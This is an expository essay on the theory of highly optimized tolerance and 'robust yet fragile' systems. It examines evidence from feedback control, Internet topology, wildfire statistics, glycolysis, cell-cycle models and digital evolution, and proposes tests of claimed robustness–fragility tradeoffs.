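A conserved total of sensitivity might suggest that feedback only exchanges one problem for another. The history of the feedback amplifier shows why that is wrong. In the 1920s, long-distance telephone lines needed powerful amplifiers, but the gain of those built from vacuum tubes kept drifting. Khammash (2016), in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, quotes Harold Black of Bell Labs on the result: somebody had to adjust the equipment every hour, day and night. In 1927, Black had the idea of subtracting a fraction β of the output from the input. If the amplifier alone has gain A, the gain with feedback is

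G = A/(1 + Aβ),

which is very nearly 1/β when Aβ is large. A pair of resistors sets β.

Suppose an amplifier's tubes provide a gain of A = 100,000 and its resistors feed back a fraction β = 1/11 of the output. The overall gain G is then almost exactly 11. If A falls by half, G changes by only about 0.01%, but a 1% error in β changes G by about 1%, so the overall gain is now much more sensitive to the resistors than to the tubes.

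This formula has a conserved quantity too. When A rises by 1%, G rises by about 1/(1 + Aβ) of a percent. When β rises by 1%, G falls by about Aβ/(1 + Aβ) of a percent. These two fractions always add up to 1. Without feedback, G is sensitive only to A, and feedback shifts almost all of that sensitivity to β. The shift is worthwhile because the amplifier's gain can vary by orders of magnitude, while good resistors hardly change. However, feedback also reduces the overall gain from 100,000 to 11.

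*Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* also describes control as the management of fragility. Its model of a growing tissue uses feedback to make output insensitive to the number of stem cells and their rates of growth and death, but the output then depends on the strength of the feedback.

Engineers can do the same with frequencies. Bode's integral fixes the total, but they can put the excess sensitivity at frequencies where they expect disturbances to be weak. If strong disturbances later arrive at those frequencies, the controller will amplify them, and the damage will be due partly to the constraint set by Bode's integral and partly to the wrong forecast.

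### Optimal for noise, unprepared for error

A system can also be fragile because its designer's calculation omits a hazard. By the 1970s, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control was a standard way to design controllers for systems with random noise. The method assumes that the engineer's model of the system is correct and that Gaussian noise disturbs both the system and the measurements. It then finds the controller that minimizes, on average, a combination of squared deviations and squared control effort.

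When a controller can measure the complete state of the system without noise, the optimal design is guaranteed to keep the system stable even if the controller's actions turn out to be nearly twice as strong as the designer assumed. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such guarantee exists when the controller must estimate the state from noisy measurements.

The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, of which the controller measures only one. Let m be the actual strength of the controller's action, divided by the strength that the designer assumed. If m reaches

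1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q),

the system is unstable. Here σ is the intensity of the noise that disturbs the system, relative to the noise in the measurements, and q is the weight that the designer gives to deviations, relative to control effort. With σ and q both equal to 1, the system can tolerate an excess of only about 5.6%. With both equal to 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough to make it unstable. The controller is still optimal for the noise it was designed for.

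The margin in Doyle's example is so small because the average cost that LQG minimizes does not account for errors in m. Bode's integral does not require a margin this small. The system is unstable without control, so some excess sensitivity is unavoidable, but a controller that responds to the measured variable and its rate of change can stabilize it and tolerate much larger errors in m. By definition, that controller has a higher average cost under the assumed noise than the LQG controller. Doyle adds that it is easy to find systems that are stable on their own and still end up with arbitrarily small margins.

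As a remedy, Doyle suggested giving up some accuracy in the estimates by designing for additional, fictitious noise. The kind of noise matters, because in the counterexample, assuming more of the original noise increases σ and makes the margin smaller, although engineers had often treated this as a way to make a controller less sensitive.

### How to test a claimed tradeoff

Accounts of HOT can blur these differences. An article in Scientific Computing World, for example, introduces HOT as a view of biological robustness and then moves on to the idea that robustness is conserved. But no known conservation law forces the forest to have huge fires. And Bode's integral applies to every controller that stabilizes the system, including a badly designed one, so it cannot by itself show that optimization made a system fragile. Any claim that a system's robustness has made it fragile should therefore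 be tested with three questions.

Anyone who claims that a conserved quantity links robustness to fragility should be able to name it, state the conditions under which it stays fixed, and show that it has the same value for designs that nobody has optimized. If such a quantity exists, redesign can only move the fragility, which helps if it moves to a place where disturbances are small or parts are reliable.

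When resources are limited, protection in one place competes with protection in another only if the system already uses its resources well. More resources can reduce every loss at once, as doubling the 18 units would in the five regions. A system that wastes resources can improve in several respects without getting worse in others. Measurements of yeast show why the tradeoff has to be demonstrated in each case. *Performance and robustness analysis reveals phenotypic trade-offs in yeast* reports that strong performance went with weak robustness for ethanol yield, biomass yield and cell dry weight, but that performance and robustness rose together for specific growth rate.

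A design may be fragile simply because its designer left out a hazard. One can test this by adding the hazard to the calculation, optimizing again with the same resources, and measuring how much of the original performance is lost. If the loss is small, the old design was fragile mainly because of what it ignored. A large loss suggests a real conflict between the original performance and protection against the added hazard, though it takes a proof to show that no other design could avoid it.

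## Do engineered systems fit the theory?

HOT's best-known dispute over a real system concerns the Internet. Both sides agreed that the Internet is robust yet fragile, but they disagreed about where it is fragile. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) tried to explain the fragility by the uneven distribution of links. They simulated a scale-free network, in which the number of links per node follows a power law, and one in which most nodes have a similar number of links. Each network had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They then removed nodes and measured the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes.

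In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random left this length unchanged, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. The network broke into small pieces once about 18% of the nodes had been removed in this targeted way. The more even network broke up at about 28%, and it made little difference whether the nodes were chosen at random or for having the most links.

The contrast was sharper on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on path lengths, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled them. Removing about 3% of the nodes, again the best-connected ones, broke the network into disconnected pieces.

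### Where the hubs are

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, replied that the Internet's routers form a very different network. A router can handle only limited traffic, which it must share among its links, and long-distance links are expensive. Network companies therefore collect the traffic of many users at the edge and send it across the core on a few very fast lines. Routers with a great many links sit at the edge and serve slow connections. Abilene, an academic backbone whose operators published its full specifications, joined routers in 11 US cities through a sparse mesh of fast links and had no hubs in its core. Doyle and colleagues report that commercial networks follow the same pattern, though the companies do not allow anyone to publish the details.

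Two networks can have the same number of links at every node and still break up very differently when they lose a hub. Suppose a network has one hub with 10 links, 90 nodes with two links each and 10 nodes with one. These nodes can form a spider, with the hub in the middle of ten arms, each a string of ten nodes. Removing the hub splits the spider into ten pieces of ten nodes. The same nodes can also form a broom, in which the hub joins nine single nodes to the end of a string of 91. Removing the hub disconnects the nine single nodes but leaves the string in one piece. The broom is more vulnerable near the middle of the string, where losing a node with only two links cuts the network in half.

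Doyle and colleagues made this comparison with four larger networks, all with the same power-law distribution of links. One, HOTnet, is a simplified version of Abilene with its best-connected routers at the edge. Another, SFnet, has interconnected hubs in its core. With realistic limits on what each router can handle, HOTnet could carry about 576 gigabits per second and SFnet only about 4.9, because its hubs became bottlenecks. Doyle and colleagues also removed the routers whose loss did the most damage, one after another, and let the traffic find new routes. SFnet was fragile to the loss of its hubs, as Albert and colleagues would have predicted, but HOTnet was not. Even after substantial damage, HOTnet carried more traffic than SFnet did intact.

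Doyle and colleagues score how central a network's hubs are by multiplying the numbers of links at the two ends of each connection and adding up the products. The total is 540 for the spider and 468 for the broom. Divided by the highest possible total, the score is 1 for SFnet, 0.61 for a typical randomly grown network and 0.34 for HOTnet. Random growth tends to produce high scores, so models based on it almost never generate anything like HOTnet. But a low score does not guarantee good performance, since the fourth network, a badly planned chain, scored 0.33 and performed poorly.

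HOTnet also passes Carlson and Doyle's test of rearranging the parts. When Doyle and colleagues swapped random pairs of links, leaving each router with as many links as before, HOTnet quickly lost most of its capacity, while similar swaps hardly improved SFnet. This is better evidence than is available for most systems, because the less organized networks have the same parts as HOTnet. But it shows only that HOTnet's performance depends on how those parts are arranged. HOTnet also tolerates the loss of routers better than SFnet, even though Doyle and colleagues did not design it for that, so in this respect design improved both performance and robustness.

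The two sides were also partly describing different networks. Each node on Albert and colleagues' map was an autonomous system, a whole network under one administration, such as an Internet provider. Removing one is like switching off all of a company's routers at once, so evidence about single routers does not directly refute what they found. Still, *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* compares three maps of autonomous systems with artificial variants and finds that, even at that level, robustness to cascading failures depends on more than link counts, including features such as how nodes cluster together. In their later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, Albert and Barabási accept that robustness almost always has a dynamical side, but they deal only with the pattern of links. *Towards attack tolerant networks*, written 18 years after the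 original claim, still repeats it for the router network, although the map showed autonomous systems, not routers.

Doyle and colleagues argue that the Internet's real fragility lies in its protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data. The protocols let traffic flow around a component that disappears, whether through an accident or an attack. They protect much less against a component that stays connected but misbehaves, a failure that Doyle and colleagues call "failing on". Worms, viruses, spam and denial-of-service attacks all exploit mechanisms that normally keep the network working, and the ARPANET's collapse in 1980 was the same kind of failure. But this part of the argument rests on examples. HOTnet models routers and links but not protocols, so it cannot show that optimization caused this fragility.

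### Codes, web pages and fires

Records of losses provide another test. In their paper on the budget model, Doyle and Carlson compared it with data on compressed files, web traffic and forest fires, and reported "excellent agreement". The model predicts that the frequency of events of at least a given size, plotted on logarithmic scales, follows a straight line with slope −1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. Fires spread over a surface, so their slope should be −1/2. A web document is more like a line that its designer cuts into files, so the slope for web traffic should be −1. Data compression has no geometry and no heavy tail.

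The theory's assumption of a designer is plausible for websites. In *Heavy Tails, Generalized Coding, and Optimal Web Layout* (2001), the designer divides a site into files to minimize the average download while keeping the site easy to navigate. As in the forest, the best layout puts what people often want in small files and what they rarely want in large ones. *Heavy-Tailed Distributions, Generalized Source Coding and Optimal Web Layout Design* reports that power laws appeared under every assumption tried, for a wide variety of user behaviour. The explanation therefore does not depend on a particular account of how people browse, but this also means that a power law in web traffic is little evidence for any one account.

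The three cases together are more persuasive than any one alone. The model predicts steeper power laws in lower dimensions, and Manning and colleagues note that data usually show this trend, while models based on criticality predict the opposite. However, this prediction assumes that protection takes the form of thin barriers. Manning and colleagues point out that protection could also be spread through an area like a sponge or act from single points like sprinklers, which would change how losses depend on resources. Because researchers have so much freedom to choose the model, a good fit to three kinds of data is only moderate evidence. The compression result adds the least, since Shannon's theory already explained it.

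Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005) found that both historical fire catalogs and a detailed fire simulation agreed with a HOT model. But it is unclear who or what does the optimizing in a wild landscape. *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response* suggests that companies might balance yield against risk in a managed forest, while elsewhere the vegetation might have adapted to local fires through tradeoffs between growth and resilience. Data on fire sizes cannot show that either process occurred.

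### Why the predicted slopes differ

On a surface, the steeper law that Newman and colleagues derived has a slope of −3/2, and their simulations agreed with it. But they noted that real fires have a slope of about −1/2. (Carlson and Doyle's own simulations had given about −1, which Newman and colleagues thought might be due to too few data points.)

If the largest fire is a million times the size of the smallest, the largest 1% of fires burn about 90% of the total area with a slope of −1/2, but only about a fifth with a slope of −3/2. *Spatial and temporal pattern of wildfires in California from 2000 to 2019* cites several studies that attribute 90% of wildfire damage to 1% of fires, which is much closer to the figure for a slope of −1/2.

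The two HOT models agree about any single place. On a surface, the best design lets fires reach size l only where the probability of a spark is proportional to l<sup>−3/2</sup>. To work out how often fires of each size occur, one must also know how much land has fires of that size:

frequency of size l ∝ l<sup>−3/2</sup> × amount of land where fires have size l.

In Newman and colleagues' forest, the sparks follow a bell curve, and the amount of land in patches of size l falls as 1/l, so patches of size 10 to 100 cover as much land in total as patches of size 100 to 1,000. The frequency of fires of size l then falls as l<sup>−5/2</sup>, and the chance of a fire of *at least* size l falls as l<sup>−3/2</sup>.

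Doyle and Carlson's model has a list of events instead of a map. Manning and colleagues explain that getting a smooth distribution from the list requires assuming that the possible losses lie close together, and they assume even spacing. There are then ten times as many kinds of event between sizes 100 and 1,000 as between 10 and 100. The frequency of fires of size l falls only as l<sup>−3/2</sup>, and the chance of a fire of at least size l falls as l<sup>−1/2</sup>.

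The shallower slope could come from Manning and colleagues' sparse firebreaks or from a different pattern of sparks. If the density of sparks falls as the cube of the distance from some centre, the best patch size grows as the square of the distance. The area of land within that distance also grows as its square, so equal steps in patch size contain equal amounts of land, as the budget model assumes. The slope is then −1/2 even under Newman and colleagues' method. They also found that the exponent depends on the distribution of sparks whenever that distribution has a power-law tail.

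HOT is therefore compatible with the observed slope, but it cannot predict that slope without measurements of where fires start. Manning and colleagues knew of no clear case in which real data followed the steeper law. They suggested that this may be because the steeper law should hold for small fires, outages and downloads, which people rarely record.

### What a heavy tail can show

Fire records show how hard it is to tell a power law from similar distributions. The study of Californian wildfires fitted five distributions, including a power law and a log-normal, to records from the eighty years before 2000 and the twenty years after. All five captured the main shape of the data. In 2009, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman proposed a stricter procedure that estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood, tests whether the data could plausibly have come from that power law, and compares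 the power law with alternatives. They applied it to two dozen data sets that other researchers had described as following power laws, and only some passed.

Passing such a test would not establish the cause. *The emergence of scale-free fires in Australia* obtains power laws from a model of vegetation on a grid in which no planner places firebreaks. Failing the test would not rule out optimization either, because a risk-averse designer deliberately cuts off the tail of large events. Manning and colleagues themselves call statistical distributions "only a starting point" for understanding how systems fail.

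A better test would compare different places within one landscape. Under Doyle and Carlson's rule, the size of a fire on a surface should be proportional to p<sup>−2/3</sup>, where p is the local probability of ignition. Where fires start a thousand times less often, they should be a hundred times as large. In a randomly planted forest, fire size would not depend on where sparks land. However, remote land could have rarer and larger fires without any optimization, because it has fewer people to start fires and is harder for fire crews to reach.

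The shapes of burnt areas provide separate evidence, because HOT predicts compact patches, while fires at a critical point should have ragged, fractal outlines. Carlson's group at UCSB has looked at the shapes of fire scars as well as their sizes. For engineered systems, swapping links as in HOTnet is a better approach, because it changes how the parts are arranged without changing the parts themselves.

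### A forest with many owners

HOT's forest has a single designer, but the Internet and the power grid have many owners, each responsible for only a part. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided a forest of 128 by 128 sites into equal square plots, with the number of owners ranging from one to 16,384 (one per site). Each owner tried to maximize the expected number of surviving trees on their own plot, minus the cost of planting. The probability of lightning followed a bell curve centred on one corner. A program let the owners revise their plots repeatedly to approximate a Nash equilibrium, where no owner can do better by changing only their own plot.

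Owners' interests conflict even in a simple line of 10,000 sites where planting is free and lightning is equally likely to strike any site. According to Vorobeychik and colleagues' formulas, a single owner would leave a gap after about every 99 trees and expect to keep about 9,800 trees. If every site has a different owner, an empty site is worth nothing to its owner, so everyone plants unless their tree would be certain to burn. The best possible equilibrium has one gap in the middle and saves about half the trees. In the worst equilibrium, there are no gaps and every tree burns.

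On the grid, free planting was less disastrous as long as the plots were not too small. The total yield fell slowly until there were about 256 owners, then dropped sharply, and was close to zero with 4,096. Owners of medium-sized plots gave up some land for firebreaks to protect themselves from their neighbours, and adjoining owners often built breaks that served them both. As a result, the number of trees at first fell as the number of owners rose. The placement of the firebreaks also depended less and less on where lightning was common. With only 16 owners, they were already spread almost evenly over the grid.

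This even spread made the forest less fragile to a change in where lightning struck. When Vorobeychik and colleagues moved the centre of the lightning to random places, forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners were much less sensitive to the move than the single designer's forest. Forests at the lower end of that range had given up little of their original yield. The improvement was a side effect, since none of the owners had planned for the lightning to move.

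Large fires, however, became more common as the number of owners grew. The tail of the distribution grew heavier in every setting that Vorobeychik and colleagues tried, and with many owners it no longer looked much like a power law. In the single designer's forest, exposure to huge fires and sensitivity to changed lightning go together, but here exposure rose while sensitivity fell. These are simulations with identical square plots, so the numbers of owners at which behaviour changes may not carry over to real networks. But they show that a heavier tail can come from worse coordination instead of better optimization, and need not mean greater sensitivity to new hazards.

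## Are living cells robust yet fragile for the same reason?

Natural selection could shape cells as a designer would, by favouring those that withstand the hazards they meet most often. Carlson and Doyle applied HOT to biology on this basis. When Whitacre's *Degeneracy* (2010) surveyed work on robustness in living systems, the support for this application was still mostly "theoretical arguments".

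The most fully worked-out case since then has been glycolysis, the chain of reactions that breaks down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that supplies energy throughout the cell. Glycolysis is robust yet fragile, but its fragility is more like a feedback controller's than the designed forest's.

### Spending ATP to make ATP

For each molecule of glucose, the early reactions of glycolysis consume two molecules of ATP and the later ones produce four. ATP also inhibits phosphofructokinase (PFK), the enzyme that catalyzes one of the early reactions, so the pathway speeds up when ATP runs low. But when it speeds up, the early reactions use more ATP before the later ones can replace it.

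Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, reduced the pathway to two quantities: the level of ATP, y, and the total amount of intermediate products, x. PFK turns glucose into intermediates at a rate F. A later enzyme, pyruvate kinase (PK), turns the intermediates into ATP at a rate G. The rest of the cell uses ATP at a rate 1 + δ, where δ is a change in demand. Then

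dx/dt = F − G,

dy/dt = −qF + (q + 1)G − (1 + δ),

with F = 2y<sup>a</sup>/(1 + y<sup>2h</sup>) and G = 2kx/(1 + y<sup>2g</sup>).

- q is the ATP that the pathway invests for each unit it gains, which is 1 in glycolysis.
- k is the speed of the second reaction. It rises with the amount and efficiency of the enzymes.
- h and g are the strengths with which ATP inhibits PFK and PK.
- a is the strength with which the first reaction depends on ATP as an ingredient, also 1 in glycolysis.

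The units are chosen so that y = 1 in the normal state, with both reactions running at a rate of 1. Near that state, a 1% fall in ATP speeds up the first reaction by h − a percent, so h − a is the net strength of the feedback. If demand rises by 1%, the first reaction must run 1% faster to meet it, which requires ATP to settle about 1/(h − a) percent lower. Stronger feedback therefore keeps the ATP level steadier.

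However, Chandra and colleagues show that the normal state is stable only if

0 < h − a < (k + g(1 + q))/q.

If the feedback is too weak, a shortage of ATP slows the first reaction, which worsens the shortage. The feedback also has an upper limit because there is a delay between consuming ATP and producing it. A small deviation grows or fades at two rates, whose sum is q(h − a) − k − g(1 + q) and whose product is k(h − a). It fades only if the sum is negative and the product is positive. The term q(h − a) is the extra ATP that the feedback immediately consumes in response to a shortage, which deepens the shortage. When this term equals k + g(1 + q), the level of ATP oscillates indefinitely.

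If q and a are both 1, k is 3, and ATP does not inhibit PK (g = 0), h must lie between 1 and 4. With h = 2, ATP settles 1% lower for each 1% of extra demand. With h = 3, it settles only 0.5% lower but fluctuates more before settling. With h = 4, the formula gives a drop of a third of a percent, but the pathway has reached the limit and oscillates instead of settling. If ATP also inhibits PK, with g = 1, the limit on h rises to 6, so ATP can settle at h = 4.

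A cell can therefore have a steadier supply without oscillation, but a higher k requires more enzyme or a more efficient one, and a higher g requires a more complex form of PK.

More sophisticated feedback on PFK would not remove the problem. Chandra and colleagues proved that with any linear controller that adjusts the first reaction according to the ATP level, ATP swings at least q/(k + gq) times as much as demand at some frequency. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Autocatalytic Pathways* (Siami, Motee and colleagues, 2017) derives the same limit for a nonlinear model and any stabilizing feedback on the first reaction. The pathway has to use some ATP before it can make more, and Bode's integral is especially restrictive for systems that first respond in the wrong direction. According to Chandra and colleagues, feedback from the intermediates can loosen the limits, but it makes the pathway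 less efficient.

This limit applies to every version of the pathway, including one that selection has not tuned. The model also allows a comparison that most biological cases don't, with a pathway that needs no ATP to start (q = 0). In that pathway, h has no upper limit, and feedback can be arbitrarily strong without causing oscillation. The fragility therefore comes from spending ATP to make ATP.

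Selection may still have influenced how close real cells come to the limit. With q = a = 1, the pathway is stable at every value of k as long as 0 < h − 1 < 2g, and Chandra and colleagues report that most estimates of h and g satisfy this. Enzyme levels in a cell fluctuate, so stability that doesn't depend on k is useful. If selection favoured the inhibition of PK for this reason, the pathway became less fragile but needed a more complex enzyme. However, we can't tell from the estimates why cells lie in the safe range.

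### Ripples in yeast

The model predicts the most trouble when k is low and q is high, and Chandra and colleagues tried to create those conditions in baker's yeast. They grew cells on ethanol, starved them briefly, and then switched them abruptly to glucose without oxygen. Cells grown on ethanol had less of the enzymes for the intermediate reactions than cells grown on glucose, which should lower k. They then tracked NADH, a fluorescent molecule that glycolysis also produces, in single cells. In some cells, the NADH level oscillated before settling at a higher value. The period was close to the 36 seconds that others had measured in suspensions of yeast. Cells grown on glucose did not show these oscillations.

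This agrees with the model's qualitative prediction but doesn't test the inequality. Chandra and colleagues did not vary the strength of the feedback to see whether oscillation began where the formula predicts, and growing yeast on ethanol can change much besides k. They acknowledge that the model has limited quantitative predictive power and suggest altering the enzymes by mutation in a future experiment.

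None of their cells oscillated indefinitely under any treatment they tried. As of 2011, experimenters had seen spontaneous, sustained oscillations in yeast only in cell-free extracts and dense suspensions. Chandra and colleagues suggest that extracts can reach extreme conditions that intact cells have evolved to avoid.

They also consider the oscillation a side effect with no purpose, but this may not be true of every cell. According to *Modelling chronotaxicity of cellular energy metabolism*, oscillations help maintain a high ratio of ATP to its spent form, ADP. *Glucose Oscillations Can Activate an Endogenous Oscillator in Pancreatic Islets* models insulin-secreting cells in which slow oscillations in glycolysis drive bursts of electrical activity. Those oscillations come from a different loop, in which PFK's product activates the enzyme. If oscillation is useful in the pancreas, the limit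 on feedback could still hold, but oscillation would not always be a failure.

### A test on the cell cycle

Nayak, Salim and colleagues tested HOT more directly in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (2008). They studied the cell cycle, the series of steps by which a cell copies its DNA and divides. At checkpoints in the cycle, networks of proteins determine whether the cell goes on to the next step. The researchers reasoned that if these networks were HOT, their most fragile reactions would often be faulty in cancers and often be targeted by cancer treatments.

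They took three published models and generated 500 random sets of parameters for each (150 for the largest model, according to a note to their results). In the main analysis, they randomly changed each parameter, such as a reaction rate, by up to a factor of ten. For every set, they calculated how strongly a small change in each parameter would alter the levels of all the proteins over time. They then ranked the parameters by average sensitivity and counted down the list until they reached 95% of the total sensitivity.

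| Model | Parameters | Number carrying 95% of the sensitivity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before DNA copying (G1/S) | 44 | 29 | 65.9% |
| Checkpoint before division (G2/M) | 40 | 13 | 32.5% |
| Whole cycle | 74 | 57 | 77.0% |

Only the G2/M list is short. For the whole cycle, Nayak and colleagues found that 57 of the 74 parameters carry 95% of the total sensitivity, the same number you would expect if sensitivities were spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The actual ranking is more uneven, since most of the 57 have less than a quarter of the top parameter's sensitivity, but you can't tell this from the count alone.

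Nayak and colleagues then searched the literature for drugs that act on the sensitive steps. Reactions involving the enzyme CDC25 and the two-protein complex cyclin E–CDK2 were near the top of the G1/S list. Several CDC25 inhibitors had slowed tumour cell growth in the laboratory, and an inhibitor of cyclin E–CDK2 had reached an early clinical trial. Flavopiridol, which blocks several proteins of the CDK family, was in 52 active early-stage trials. The most sensitive step at G2/M was the activation of another complex, cyclin B–CDK1, and researchers had tried bryostatin-1, which interferes with it, against several blood cancers.

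From these matches, Nayak and colleagues inferred a strong correlation between how fragile a step is and how well drugs against it work. But they did not calculate the correlation, and they call the comparison "anecdotal". It lacks a count of the drugs that act on steps the models rank as robust. A drug that acted on a random parameter of the whole-cycle model would have a 77% chance of matching the sensitive list. A match with the much shorter G2/M list is less likely to arise by chance, but cyclin B–CDK1 is central to that checkpoint, so a drug developer might well choose it without using HOT. Also, the fact that a drug is in a trial shows only that someone thought its target was promising, not that the drug works.

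Some of the evidence that Nayak and colleagues cite suggests robustness rather than fragility. Mice without CDK2 were born healthy. Mice lacking either of the two cyclin E genes showed no obvious harm, and those lacking both died before birth unless the placenta still had cyclin E. Other proteins may do the work of the missing ones. Whitacre calls this kind of partial overlap degeneracy, meaning that components can replace each other under some conditions but do different jobs under others. A simplified model can easily omit such substitutes and so make a reaction look more critical than it is.

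### Uneven sensitivity without tuning

Even a perfect match with drug targets would not show that selection had made these steps fragile, because Nayak and colleagues had no unevolved control network to compare with the real one. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, show how much this matters. They examined 17 published models, including models of metabolism, biological clocks and the cell cycle, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. For each one, they measured how much its behaviour changed as the parameters moved away from their published values. If χ² is the average squared change in the levels of the molecules over time, then for small changes

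χ² ≈ ½ Σ λ<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i</sub>².

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the distance moved along the i-th independent direction, measured in the logarithms of the parameters, and λ<sub>i</sub> is the curvature in that direction. Each direction is a combination of parameters that change together. The curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian matrix.

In all 17 models, the curvatures were spread roughly evenly over many powers of ten. In 16 of them, the largest curvature was more than a million times the smallest, so producing the same change in behaviour required moving the parameters over 1,000 times as far in the least sensitive direction as in the most sensitive one. Gutenkunst and colleagues call such models sloppy.

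One of the 17 models has 48 parameters and describes how cells respond to growth factors. Fitting it to 14 experiments left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50, but the model still made precise predictions because the fit constrained the few combinations of parameters that mattered. One of these predictions depended on only 24 parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that measuring 23 of them precisely, but knowing the last only to within a factor of 1,000, would leave the prediction too uncertain to be useful, even though each parameter would be better known than after the fit.

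A sloppy model is robust yet fragile because it tolerates large changes to its parameters in some directions and hardly any in others. Selection could have produced this pattern in the evolved systems that nearly all of the 17 models describe, but the pattern also appears in models of the forces between atoms and in fits of sums of exponentials, which did not evolve. When Gutenkunst and colleagues set every concentration and rate constant in the growth-factor model to 1, its curvatures still spanned five powers of ten, so sloppiness does not require finely tuned values. They did not change the model's wiring, which selection might still have shaped.

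Nayak and colleagues also found that the ranking of parameters in the G1/S model hardly depended on whether they varied the parameters by up to 50% or up to a hundredfold (the rank correlation was 0.90). They suggest that the network's connections may matter more than the parameter values. If selection had created the fragile steps by tuning reaction rates, such large random changes should have disturbed the ranking more.

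Sloppiness does not fully explain Nayak and colleagues' rankings, because it concerns combinations of parameters, whereas the researchers changed one parameter at a time. A model can be very sloppy and still be about equally sensitive to each parameter alone if every sensitive combination involves many parameters. Still, uneven sensitivity is so common that finding it in the cell cycle is weak evidence of optimization.

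A better test would compare the real network with many model networks that are built from the same proteins and still control division, much as HOTnet was compared with rewired versions that had the same parts. If HOT is right, the real network will cope better than the models with ordinary disturbances, such as changes in nutrients, and worse with rare ones. Nayak and colleagues varied the parameters inside their models but did not compare common hazards with rare ones.

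### Disease and the body's own defences

The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano extended the idea from networks inside cells to whole diseases. In *Metabolic Syndrome and Robustness Tradeoffs*, he, Oda and colleagues consider the metabolic syndrome, a combination of obesity, insulin resistance, high blood fats and high blood pressure that often leads to type 2 diabetes. They argue that selection prepared the human body for scarce food, hard physical work and frequent infections. Insulin resistance, for instance, can keep sugar available to the brain when food is short, but it does lasting damage when food is plentiful and people move little. In HOT's terms, the common hazards have changed, as when sparks start to fall on the forest's largest patches.

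Csete and Doyle (2004) describe metabolism as a bow tie, in which many nutrients feed into a small set of common molecules, from which the cell makes everything else. This arrangement is flexible, but parasites can hijack the common molecules. One argument is that tumours also exploit normal physiology, surviving better by turning up processes that normally keep the body alive.

Kitano also described the tumour itself as a robust system. *Comparisons of Robustness and Sensitivity between Cancer and Normal Cells* attributes this robustness to the diversity of a tumour's cells, redundancy and feedback loops. A drug that kills most of the cells may therefore leave some that can regrow. But this robustness belongs to the tumour, whose cells mutate and compete inside the patient, so it is not evidence that the body's own robustness had to make the body vulnerable to cancer.

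Parts of this account rest on observation. The features of the metabolic syndrome occur together, tumours use normal growth processes, and many become resistant to drugs. It is much less certain that selection for robustness produced these weaknesses, or that a body without them would have to be less robust in some other way. Comparisons with firebreaks or internet protocols make this plausible, but they are analogies. Even the claim that cancer cells are unusually robust was hard to check. *New Measurement Methods of Network Robustness and Response Ability via Microarray Data* noted that there was still no useful computational method for comparing their robustness with that of normal cells, and proposed one. Other researchers have still taken up Kitano's ideas, and *Origin of cancer* considers his view of the tumour as a robust system relevant to understanding malignancy.

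The diabetes argument could be tested in animals by weakening one of the responses that supposedly protect against famine or infection. If the tradeoff is real, the altered animals should do worse than normal ones when food is scarce or infections are common, and better when food is plentiful. If they did better when food was plentiful and no worse otherwise, the response would be harmful without making the animals more robust.

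## What does selection under random mutation leave exposed?

It is hard to know which hazards selection prepared a living animal's traits for. In simulated evolution, researchers can set the mutation rate and the hazards, then repeat a run with only one of them changed, so they can test directly what selection protects against and what it doesn't.

A high mutation rate selects for mutational robustness, the degree to which an organism's fitness survives random mutations. Suppose that each copy of a genotype carries U new mutations on average, that a fraction d of all mutations are lethal, and that the rest do nothing. The share of copies without a lethal mutation is e<sup>−Ud</sup>, so a genotype that replicates at rate w grows at the rate

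w e<sup>−Ud</sup>.

For example, a fast genotype might have w = 1.5 and d = 0.8, and a slow one w = 1 and d = 0.4. At half a mutation per copy, the fast genotype grows at 1.01 and the slow one at 0.82. At two mutations per copy, the fast genotype grows at 0.30 and the slow one at 0.45. Their growth rates are equal at about one mutation per copy.

Wilke and Adami (2003) describe the same effect in whole populations. Under some conditions, selection favors mutational robustness more strongly than fast replication, and a population's average fitness rises even though its members replicate more slowly.

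### Random mutations and the flattest peak

In 2001, Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and colleagues tested this with digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. From each of 40 ancestors they evolved two populations under identical conditions, except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant genotype from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made the two genotypes in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower one won in every pair once the mutation rate was high enough.

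In its announcement of the work, Caltech described the fast genotype as sitting on a "high and narrow peak", where most steps lead steeply down. The slower genotypes sat on lower but flatter peaks, so a typical mutation did them less harm. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest".

The result is clear, but it covers only the 12 pairs with a large difference in speed, so we can't infer from it how often evolution produces such a contrast. The mutations were all random rather than chosen for their effect, and the organisms stayed in the same environment.

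In the formula, growth depends on d, the fraction of mutations that are lethal, and not on which mutations those are. The robust genotype in the example has half as many lethal mutations as the fast one, but an attacker who knows one of its lethal mutations can still kill it with that single change. Selection of this kind improves the average outcome but favors neither a milder nor a more severe worst case. Researchers could test this in digital organisms by making every possible single mutant of a fast genotype and of its flat competitor, then comparing the mutations' worst effects as well as their average effects.

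A high mutation rate does not always lead to flatness, either. Krakauer and Plotkin (2002), in *Redundancy, antiredundancy, and the robustness of genomes*, point out that redundancy is less common in organisms with high mutation rates and large populations, and that some of these organisms are even hypersensitive to mutation. One possible reason is that healthy relatives replace a mutant that dies at once, while a slightly damaged one survives and passes the damage on. The formula does not capture this effect because it treats every mutation as either lethal or harmless.

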